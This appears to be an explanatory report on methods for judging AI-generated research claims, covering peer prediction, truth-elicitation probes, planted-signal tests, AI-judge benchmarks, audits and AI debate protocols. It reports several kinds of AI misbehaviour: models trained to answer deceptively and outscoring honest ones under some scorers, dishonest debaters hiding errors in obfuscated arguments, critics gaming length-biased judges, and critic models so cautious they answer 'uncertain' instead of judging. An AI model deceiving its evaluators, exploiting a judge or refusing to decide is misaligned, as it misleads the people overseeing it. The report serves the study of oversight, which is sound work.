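The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, scores answers when the correct one is unknown. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted, and people also earn points for accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of biologists say that a gene claim is false, but biologists on average expected only 10% to say so. Answering "false" then earns ln(0.3 ÷ 0.1) = 1.10, while answering "true" earns ln(0.7 ÷ 0.9) = −0.25. The method can therefore favour a minority opinion that a vote would reject.

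Qiu and colleagues prove that no model can gain by being the only one to lie if the models share the same background expectations and the expert reports its estimates honestly. With a large and varied group, this remains approximately true even if the models' expectations differ. The researchers tested the method on more than 37,000 questions in 85 subjects, using models ranging in size from 135 million to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

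In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. Retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used in the scoring had only 135 million parameters. It worked better than training on ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge. In other tests, such judges did worse than chance at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size.

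However, the results depended heavily on the choice of expert. The next table shows the correlation between a score and whether the answer was right. Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, so how they compare with each other matters more than their size.

| Size of the scoring model (parameters) | Peer prediction | Judge rating each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
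| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction worked best here with a small expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert has to rely on the answers it reads, which makes the difference between helpful and misleading ones clearer. With the largest expert, right answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. The researchers suggest choosing an expert by testing several on questions with known answers, but the evaluator then has to assume again that what works on those questions will work on the open ones.

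A more serious problem is that models can share errors. The proof counts an answer as honest if it matches the model's belief, even if that belief is false. If ten models have all learned from the same flawed papers that a gene helps with DNA repair, that answer is honest for all of them. Each answer also makes the others easier to predict, so all ten would score well. Adding more models trained on those papers would not help.

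Similarly, in the experiments, deceptive models outscored honest ones when two or three of the four models gave deceptive answers and the expert had 7 billion parameters. The method worked better with a much smaller expert, but results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was between 0.75 and 0.82 across areas of mathematics, biology and physics, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 for general knowledge. Shared misconceptions might explain the negative correlation, but the study did not test this.

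Peer prediction therefore seems most useful for finding a model that withholds or distorts information while others answer honestly. It is much less useful for claims that most models would get wrong in the same way, which may include surprising discoveries.

### Drawing out what a model knows

A model might also have information that its answers don't reflect. Unsupervised elicitation tries to draw out the model's best judgement of what is true without training it on correct answers. Some methods look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that has the logical properties of truth.

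One well-known method shows the model each statement twice, once followed by "true" and once by "false", and records its internal activity each time. It then searches for a pattern that gives the two versions clear and opposite scores, because a statement can't be both true and false. But a pattern that tracks what a liberal would say can also give opposite scores to a political statement and its denial, so the search may find that pattern instead of one that tracks truth.

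In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, published by Anthropic, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on true and false political statements. Most of the methods picked up the statements' political leaning instead of their truth, although the prompt clearly asked about truth. On a set of online comments, they picked up whether a comment was toxic when the prompt asked about something else.

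The researchers also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer. A good method would have given the opinions middling scores. Many of the methods scored the opinions with at least as much confidence as the maths, and one marked every liberal opinion as correct.

In a third test, the methods had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. They did poorly even when half of the examples were safe, and often did worse when 99% or all of them were. This test is especially relevant to discovery claims because true ones may be rare, and a batch in which only 2% of claims are true is similarly lopsided.

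Canavan and colleagues tried combining several methods and adding some easy questions with known answers. Both sometimes helped, but nothing worked reliably on all three problems. They used Llama 3.1 models, which are old by late 2026, and did not let them reason step by step, so newer models might do better. Newer models would not remove the risk they point out, that a method can fail unnoticed when there are no answers to compare it with.

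Before relying on a method, evaluators can check for this kind of failure with a test set that separates truth from other features the method might detect instead. For example, the set could include true and false statements from both political sides. For scientific claims, it could include true findings that sound implausible and false ones that sound like textbook results. If the method scores the false ones higher, it has probably learned to detect what sounds plausible, and evaluators should give little weight to its scores for new claims.

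## Measuring how reliable the judges are

Every estimate of how likely a claim is to be true depends on the error rates of whoever judged it. In the earlier example with a 2% base rate, a claim that passed had a 15.5% chance of being true because the judge passed no more than 10% of false claims. If the judge passes 30% of them, the chance falls below 6%. An evaluator who never tested the judge would not know which figure to use.

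Evaluators can't count a judge's mistakes on claims they can't check, so they have to test the judge on other cases, where they know the answer or can use the verdict of experts who closely agree.

### A planted signal at LIGO and Virgo

Physicists once tested an entire scientific collaboration this way during a search for gravitational waves, ripples in space-time that Einstein's general relativity predicts and that nobody had detected directly by 2010. The search used the two LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy. According to LIGO, the analysts agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add several false signals to the data, or none, and keep the details in a sealed envelope until the analysis was complete.

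On 16 September 2010, both LIGO detectors recorded a strong signal of the kind expected when black holes or neutron stars spiral together. The scientists on duty alerted telescopes around the world. They nicknamed the event the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major.

To find out how often noise alone would produce such a match, the team shifted one detector's data in time by more than the time a wave takes to travel between the sites. Any match in the shifted data had to be accidental, so these data served as decoys. The team got the equivalent of 200,000 years of decoys from four months of recordings (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011, *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*). Five accidental matches were at least as strong as the candidate, a rate of one in 40,000 years. The search had covered six categories of signal, so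 the team multiplied the rate by six, which gave about one in 7,000 years.

The team also ruled out earthquakes, weather, electromagnetic disturbances and a loud glitch that had hit one detector nine seconds earlier. An independent committee checked the work, and the scientists wrote a paper and voted unanimously that they were ready to announce the first detection. On 14 March 2011, in front of 300 people and another 100 on video, they opened the envelope and learned that their colleagues had planted the signal.

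The team was right to accept the signal, because it imitated a real wave. The test therefore showed that the team could recognise a true discovery, but not how often it would accept a false one, which the decoys were meant to measure.

One success can't establish a rate, and an earlier test in 2007 went less smoothly. Organisers planted two signals. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) reports that the analysts found one, a short burst, and estimated that noise would imitate it about once in 43 years. The sociologist Harry Collins recounts in *Harry Collins's Gravitational Wave Project* that scientists argued for 18 months about what the burst was. The main search missed the other signal because a filter had discarded data from a period when earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking one detector. A second search found it in the discarded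 data, but *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) records that the organisers had already revealed the answer, so the team could no longer test how it would have handled the signal blind.

Even the signal planted in 2010 contained mistakes, because the organisers' software used an outdated model of the wave and had a sign error for one detector. The organisers meant the signal to represent a neutron star and a black hole, but the analysts concluded that it came from two black holes in a different part of the sky.

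The same design can test people who review AI claims. Someone outside the review team mixes claims with known answers into the real ones and keeps a sealed list of which claims were planted. The false claims might contain errors copied from earlier AI reports, such as a figure taken from the wrong experiment, and the true ones might be confirmed results that nobody has published yet. Reviewers know that some claims are planted, but not which ones. They take every claim through the whole review process, because a test of only the later steps would not have exposed the LIGO filter. A second person checks the planted claims for mistakes, and the organisers withdraw them before anyone acts on them.

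Physicists had a theory that predicted what a real signal should look like, but nobody has an equivalent for an unknown biological mechanism or a new definition of agency. Planted claims therefore mainly show how reviewers handle the kinds of error and discovery that someone has already thought of.

### Research proposals with known flaws

Evaluators can also collect work whose flaws other people have found. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, asked 12 AI models whether research proposals were sound, meaning that the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. They took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and had a model turn each back into a proposal by removing the results. They used the conference reviewers' soundness scores to label 641 proposals sound and 458 unsound, having excluded papers with middling scores or much disagreement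 between reviewers.

The models judged every proposal twice, once under a standard prompt and once under a strict prompt with instructions to reject anything not clearly strong. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of an approval, where 1 means the approval is no evidence either way.

| Judge | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
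| Average of 12 models, standard prompt | 74.0% | 91.8% | 1.2 |
| Average of 12 models, strict prompt | 19.9% | 36.2% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard prompt | 71.8% | 97.2% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 27.8% | 66.4% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 35.4% | 74.6% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4, strict prompt | 0% | 0% | No approvals |

Under the standard prompt, an approval is almost no evidence that a proposal is sound. A rejection is more informative, because the average model rejects 26.0% of unsound proposals but only 8.2% of sound ones, so a rejection cuts the odds that a proposal is sound to about a third of what they were. Under the strict prompt, a rejection is almost uninformative. A judge's error rates depend on both the model and the prompt, so an evaluator who changes the wording has to measure them again.

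The conference reviewers had seen the finished papers, so disappointing results may have lowered some soundness scores. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound under the standard prompt. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so the study does not show how well people do at this task. The models also date from before mid-2026, and newer ones may do better.

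Planted errors have to be as subtle as real ones, or they will make a judge look much better than it is. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and gave each one experiments that plainly did not match its hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%, but the same model approved 35.4% of the proposals that real reviewers had found unsound.

### Agreement with experts

For some judgements, such as which of two research plans is more promising, nobody can plant a clear error or look up the answer. Researchers instead compare the judge with experts, who often disagree with each other. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much the experts disagree.

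Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write three AI safety proposals for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. Each researcher scored the proposals from 1 to 5, stated their confidence, discussed disagreements with one partner, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair assigned to that question, whom the researcher had not talked to.

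| Preferences included | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

Before any filtering, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance. Discussion helped only in combination with the confidence filter, and the last two figures are based on just 58 and 18 comparisons. An AI model that classified the recorded discussions attributed 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading a proposal, and another 9% to one of them not knowing about earlier work. Discussion can fix both problems. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from different views of how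 much importance, practicality and novelty should count.

The final benchmark has 92 pairs, including some pairs of proposals for different questions. It keeps only strong-confidence preferences with a gap of at least two points. Estimated agreement between researchers on these pairs is 77%. Of 19 models, Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the worst model did so 41% of the time.

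With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of about 10 points either way. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which is some evidence of real skill. The models' errors came partly from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five models by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

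In the same month, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, published a broader measure for questions that experiments cannot settle. It combines three tests:

- **Rating arguments (60% of the score).** Models rate arguments on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, and the test compares their ratings with an expert's.
- **Consistency (20%).** Models answer related questions, and the test checks 567 logical rules, such as that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone.
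- **Decision theory (20%).** Models answer 407 multiple-choice questions about situations such as dealing with a near copy of oneself.

A score of 0 corresponds to guessing and 100 to a perfect result. Claude Opus 5 came first with 73.6. Because human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues expect even an ideal judge to score only about 85 on the arguments. The highest score such a judge could get on the whole index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

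Opus 5 scored only 51% on the safety proposals, where Fable 5 did best. A model that scores well at judging arguments may therefore judge research plans poorly, so evaluators should test a judge on the kind of claim it will assess.

### Why agreement is not truth

Suppose two experts are each right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 77% therefore fits two experts who are each right 87% of the time and two who are each right 13% of the time equally well. Shared errors make agreement even weaker evidence of accuracy. For example, nineteenth-century physicists could agree almost completely about the aether and still be wrong.

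The labels may also reflect the judgement of very few people. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels in the safety benchmark, and Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in the index. Other experts checked some of this work, with up to six rating each of about 50 arguments and then discussing them for seven to eight hours. Still, a model could gain marks by matching one person's taste, and a model with better judgement than that person would lose marks each time it correctly disagreed with a label.

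Filtering for agreement makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the difficult cases. After discussion, the safety researchers' data contained nearly 8,800 comparisons in which both sides preferred one proposal. Only 153 of these, under 2%, passed the confidence and score-gap filters. A judge's accuracy on this small, relatively clear set is weak evidence of accuracy on claims that divide experts, and a surprising discovery is likely to be such a claim.

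### Letting judges challenge the answer key

If some labels are wrong, evaluators can let the judge under test dispute them. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, call this process audit-then-score. It works as follows:

1. Experts label each claim and record their reasons.
2. An AI agent checks the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict and evidence.
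3. An auditor, usually the expert, compares the two sets of reasons and changes the label if the agent's evidence is stronger.
4. The researchers score the agent against the revised labels, then repeat the process with a stronger agent.

The researchers tried it on claims from long research reports written by AI. Each expert checked reports on questions from their own specialty. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the others. They had inserted an error into 120 of these, modelled on real mistakes by AI systems.

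Working alone, the experts were right about 60.8% of the hidden claims. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9% over three successive rounds of auditing. In the first round, the agent was right and the expert wrong on 28% of hidden claims, and the experts accepted the correction in four fifths of those cases. The expert was right and the agent wrong on another 16%, and the agent misled the expert in about one sixth of those cases. Both were wrong on another 11%, and no expert found the right answer to any of these. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the agents' evidence rather than from the experts taking a second look, and auditing cannot be relied on to correct errors that expert and agent share.

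Most of the hidden claims were false, so someone who rejected all of them would have been right 84% of the time. Even an accuracy of 90.9% is therefore weak evidence of how often the experts reject true claims. An evaluator who copies the method should hide more true claims.

The three audits together took 34.5% of the experts' time and the initial labelling took the rest, as the number of claims needing attention fell from 621 to 182. Auditing a random three quarters of the disputes gave almost the same final accuracy (89.5%) as auditing all of them. But the agents could only compare claims with existing literature, so the method is better suited to checking the reported background of a discovery than the discovery itself. Polished presentation may also sway an auditor who has to choose between two arguments.

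### Correcting for a judge's errors

Once evaluators know a judge's error rates, they can estimate how many claims in a batch are true even though they can't tell which ones. The formula dates from 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. It uses sensitivity, another name for the true-pass rate, and specificity, the share of false claims that the judge rejects:

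share of claims that are true = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity passes 30% of a batch. The formula puts the share of true claims at (0.3 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or about 14%. In a batch of 1,000 claims, about 143 would be true, and the judge would pass 129 of them. It would also pass 171 of the 857 false ones, for a total of 300. Reporting the 30% pass rate as the share of true claims would therefore overstate that share by more than a factor of two.

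The error rates are estimates too. If evaluators had measured them on 50 true and 50 false claims, the method of Lee, Zeng and colleagues would give a 95% confidence interval from zero to about 26% for the share of true claims in that batch. Most of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, because most of the batch is false. When true claims are rare, evaluators should devote more of their testing of the judge to false ones.

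*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a weak judge makes the correction unstable because the denominator approaches zero. For the average model in *SoundnessBench* under the standard prompt, the denominator is 0.918 + 0.260 − 1 = 0.178, so an error of one percentage point in the pass rate moves the estimate by more than five points. GPT-5.4 rejects everything under the strict prompt, so its denominator is exactly zero and no formula can recover information from its verdicts.

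The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new claims as on the test cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. The study used 164 pairs of review comments to measure how reliably GPT-5.4 could tell whether two comments made a similar point, then applied the resulting error rates to 65,704 pairs. The assumption is reasonable if the test pairs resemble the rest, but it can fail badly for discovery claims. Suppose GPT-5.4 passes half of a batch of real proposals. The corrected estimate of the share that are sound is 64% using the error rates from the crude planted flaws (77% sensitivity and 99% specificity), but 37% using the rates from real reviewers' labels (74.6% sensitivity and 64.6% specificity).

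### Random audits

Evaluators can audit the judge's current decisions instead of relying on old test cases. They pick accepted claims at random, to avoid the selection bias found in delayed scoring, and check each one as thoroughly as they can, for example by repeating the experiment.

An audit that finds no false claims can only put an upper limit on the share of accepted claims that are false. If 10% were false, a random audit of 30 claims would still find no false ones about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). By the rule of three, if an audit of n claims finds none false, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. That limit is about 10% for 30 claims, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

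The rule assumes that the auditor notices every false claim. If the auditor misses half of them, 30 clean audits are still consistent with a false-claim rate of nearly 20%. Planting a few false claims among the audited ones would show how many the auditor misses.

Rejected claims need auditing too, or nobody will learn which true discoveries the judge has wrongly rejected. Such errors are harder to find when true claims are rare. In the batch of 1,000 claims used earlier to define false positives and negatives, the judge rejected 830, of which 20 were true. An audit of 30 rejected claims picked at random would miss all 20 about half the time.

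## Having critics search for errors

To approve a 50-page proof, a judge has to follow every step, because a single bad one can make the approval wrong. But if someone says that the lemma on page 31 fails for n = 2, the judge only has to check that case. Adversarial review relies on this difference. Critics, who may be people or AI models, search the whole argument, and the judge rules only on the errors they report.

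Having critics search for errors works only if each critic supplies a witness, a small, separately checkable piece of evidence that an answer is wrong. A witness could be a counterexample to a lemma, an input that makes a program fail, an invalid step of algebra, or two statements in a report that contradict each other. "This proof looks too short" is not a witness, because the judge would have to read the whole proof to check that criticism.

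### A benchmark without an answer key

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, used this idea to compare AI models on mathematics without anyone supplying the right answers. The method works as follows:

1. One model writes a question and its own answer.
2. Every other model looks for a fault in the question or that answer. One upheld fault removes the question, so a model can't win by asking something impossible.
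3. Each of the other models answers the question or gives up.
4. The author accepts each answer or objects to it with a witness. It may object that the answer contains an error, or that it leaves out steps a checker would need.
5. The two models can argue about the objection for up to five turns each. The remaining models then vote on it. If they are not unanimous, a person with an advanced degree in mathematics or computer science decides.

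An answer is critique-resilient if no critic produces a valid witness against it within a fixed budget. The answering model wins if its answer survives, and the question's author wins if an objection is upheld or the model fails to answer.

Marro and colleagues turn these wins into scores with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their matches. The probability that an answer survives is:

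1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

Here β is the strength of the answering model, α is the strength of the author, and δ is how much harder this question is than the author's usual ones. If β = 2, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the answer has a 73% chance of surviving. The author's single score covers both writing hard questions and finding errors, because the two skills can't be told apart from the results. When an answer survives, the question may have been easy, or the critic may have missed an error.

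Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352. Pairing the questions with answering models gave 2,464 pairs, and 1,897 remained after the second step. The answering models gave up on 78 of these. The models that wrote the questions accepted 1,201 answers and objected to 618, and 593 of the objections succeeded. People had to settle only 61 claims, including some about the questions.

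The resulting ranking agreed well with the models' results on three mathematics competitions (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85). It also stayed the same when GPT-3.5, the weakest model, replaced the human adjudicators. However, a ranking can stay the same even if some verdicts are wrong. In one dispute, an answer gave a mathematical quantity the wrong name, and the model that wrote it admitted the mistake. GPT-3.5 agreed that the criticism was valid but still voted for the defender.

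### What survival shows

If a critic presents evidence of a specific error and an adjudicator correctly upholds it, the answer contains that error. An answer that passes may still be wrong, because passing shows only that these critics, within this budget, produced no evidence of error that these adjudicators upheld. Stronger critics may find errors that these critics missed.

Even when a critic's objection is upheld, the conclusion may still be true, since a proof with a faulty step can end in a true theorem. If the objection is that steps are missing, upholding it shows only that nobody could check the answer.

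Marro and colleagues detected some errors that critics had missed. They took pairs of surviving answers to the same question and asked GPT-5.4 whether both could be right. The two answers were incompatible in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%), so at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The share was 14% to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. This check needs no answer key, but it can't reveal an error that both answers share, and models often make the same mistakes.

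The larger the share of false claims that critics catch, the more confidence a surviving claim deserves. Suppose that 2% of claims are true and that critics never reject a true one. If they catch 90% of the false claims, a surviving claim has about a 17% chance of being true. If they catch only 9%, the chance is about 2.2%, barely higher than before the critics looked.

The evidence on how well AI critics find errors is mixed. Marro and colleagues tested eight models and concluded that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. Using GPT-5.4's verdicts as a stand-in for the truth, they found that the models were right in 88% to 96% of their critiques, while the share of their own answers that were right ranged from 16% to 99%.

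*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, 2025) found the opposite for computer programs. It tested models on incorrect programming competition entries for which human experts had already found counterexamples. The best models of early 2025 found counterexamples for fewer than 9% of the entries, although one of these models could probably have solved up to 48% of the problems from scratch. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model found only about a fifth of them.

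These results conflict less than they seem to, because checking a witness can be easy even when finding one is hard. Many of the mathematical answers may have been obviously right or wrong, while the errors in the published papers were ones their own authors had missed. Newer models have probably improved at both tasks, but an evaluator should still test the critics on planted errors before treating their failure to find errors as evidence that a claim is correct.

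### Debate between two AIs

When a judge cannot tell whether an objection is sound, a reply to the objection can help. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to debate each other. Two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss.

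"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide this last point, rather than compare the two places in every respect.

A debate can also reduce a large calculation to one small check. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million and how many fall in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob picks that half, and they repeat the process on it. After about 20 halvings, a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

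Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only fast calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. For real debaters, the proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say experiments have to test.

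*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential early test. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they could not read. The debaters had access to the story, and a program marked which of their quotations from it were genuine.

| Help for the judge | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
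| None | 48% | 60% |
| One AI adviser, arguing for an assigned answer | 54% | 78% |
| Debate between two AIs | 76% | 88% |

The verified quotations gave the judges information they otherwise lacked, which may explain much of the gain. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate had a smaller advantage over a single adviser on those tasks and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

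Elasky and colleagues then looked for the conditions under which a critic helps. In their experiments, one model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They tried five pairings of stronger and weaker models. Adding a critic, rather than relying on the solver alone, improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. The judge improved mostly by approving fewer wrong answers.

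In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to show whether the critic's advantage or the judge's checking matters more. Letting the models rebut each other had no measurable benefit, so an evaluator with limited resources may do better to get another independent critique than to extend the argument.

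In a later experiment on unfamiliar technologies, such as "mirror life" (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), debate helped human judges more than AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate. About half of the participants began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not improve after a conversation with a single adviser.

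The gain is real but leaves people only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Results for AI judges varied by model. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. The AI judges had less room to improve because they were far more accurate than people to begin with.

### Errors that neither side can locate

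To refute a lie, a critic may need to find exactly where the argument for it goes wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number of the kind used in encryption because its factors are so hard to find. A fast test shows that the number has prime factors without revealing them. Suppose a dishonest debater says that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If the debate moves to one of them, the dishonest debater splits its range in the same way. The judge will almost always end up checking a small range that contains no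 factors.

The honest debater can say only that there must be an error somewhere. But a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, and the judge may be unable to tell the two cases apart. With RSA-2048, the honest debater could at least explain that factoring is unusually hard, but the physics arguments contained no comparable clue. An AI might also create this danger honestly, by producing a long safety argument with a flaw that neither it nor any critic can find.

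One response is to make the claimant write out the full argument in steps that a person could check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates of this kind in which an honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. But writing everything out gives up much of the advantage of debate. For a large change to a program, the claimant would have to explain in detail why every part of the code works.

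*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a form of debate that gives the critic a different task. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the critic, called the estimator, gives each a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim. This continues until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. The prover earns points when it is right about the direction of the estimator's errors.

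Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of them is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover picks one, which is probably true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten smaller claims in the next round, the estimator will be off by about one point. The prover gains very little by hiding an error that it can't locate.

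The protocol must also let an honest prover win, which requires assuming that the prover knows the answers to the smaller claims and that the argument is stable. Stability means that if each smaller claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρ × ε of changing, where ρ is fairly small.

For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim "most studies support the drug" has ρ = 4. If each study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of changing, even if the errors are related. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right has ρ = 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step removes any assurance about the conclusion. The estimator can therefore defeat even a correct argument of this kind by expressing slight doubt about many steps.

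The protocol therefore rejects some true claims that rest on long, delicate arguments. Its guarantee against a dishonest prover doesn't require stability, but the estimator's work grows very quickly with the number of smaller claims in each round. The theorem is about idealised debaters, so it doesn't show how well language models would follow the protocol. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it used a faulty definition of stability, which three of the current authors found and corrected.

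### Critics that accept nothing or nearly everything

Adding critics to an AI research system can make its verdicts worse. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* (ICML 2026) tested systems in which several AI agents proposed, criticised and tried to refute scientific claims. It used five models and three kinds of task: checking biomedical claims, analysing synthetic experiments and judging novelty.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious, answering "uncertain" so often that they missed many more true claims. GPT-5.4 instead called nearly every claim valid, with a false discovery rate of 0.75. Having a model repeatedly refine its own work raised the false discovery rate for all five models.

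The false discovery rate can't summarise such behaviour by itself. Suppose three reviewers each receive 100 claims, of which 25 are true.

| Reviewer | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | False share of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "uncertain" every time | 0 | 0 | 0 ÷ 0, undefined |
| Accepts everything | 25 | 75 | 75% |
| Accepts 20 claims | 15 | 5 | 25% |

The first reviewer accepted nothing, so the share of false claims among those accepted can't be calculated. Statisticians often set it to zero in such cases, which is useful in proofs but would make this reviewer look perfect. The second reviewer's 75% is the share of false claims in the whole batch, so the review added no information. Evaluators should therefore also report how many claims a system accepted, how many true ones it missed and how often it declined to decide.

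Abstaining is still better than approving a false claim when a wrong decision would be dangerous. But someone then has to pass the claim to another reviewer or arrange a better test. Otherwise, the system avoids errors only by leaving claims unjudged.

### Setting up a review

The critics should be independent of the claimant. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain gave models 86 competition math problems and collected eight answers to each. The eight included a correct answer far more often than the model could pick it out. A fresh copy of the model would probably miss the same errors, so the critics should include different models and human specialists.

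Critics should also work separately before they discuss anything. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar AI judges, a judge that was alone in being right changed its answer more often than one that was alone in being wrong. The pattern reversed in more varied panels. Each critic may need more than one pass, since the models that searched published papers for errors rarely found the same ones again in eight separate runs.

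Critics should earn credit only for errors that an adjudicator upholds. If every objection earns credit, critics can gain by submitting long lists of doubtful ones, which waste the adjudicator's time and may hide a serious objection. Marro and colleagues had a rule that a critique could be rejected for making too many claims, though no critic tested it. A critic that finds no errors should be able to say so without penalty.

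When the claim is a statistical model, a critic can support its objection with a test, so an adjudicator can judge the test rather than how persuasively the critic argues. *CriticAL* (2024) describes an AI critic that looks for ways a model fails to match its data, then tests whether each mismatch is larger than chance would explain. When there was no real mismatch, the critic's rate of false alarms stayed close to the chosen significance threshold.

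The organisers need to decide in advance how many critics to use, how much time they get, and which data and tools they may use. Otherwise, the organisers can keep searching until they find a reason to reject an unwelcome claim, or stop early on a welcome one. Limiting the length of objections also helps. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, critics with no word limit wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the AI judge favoured long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error.

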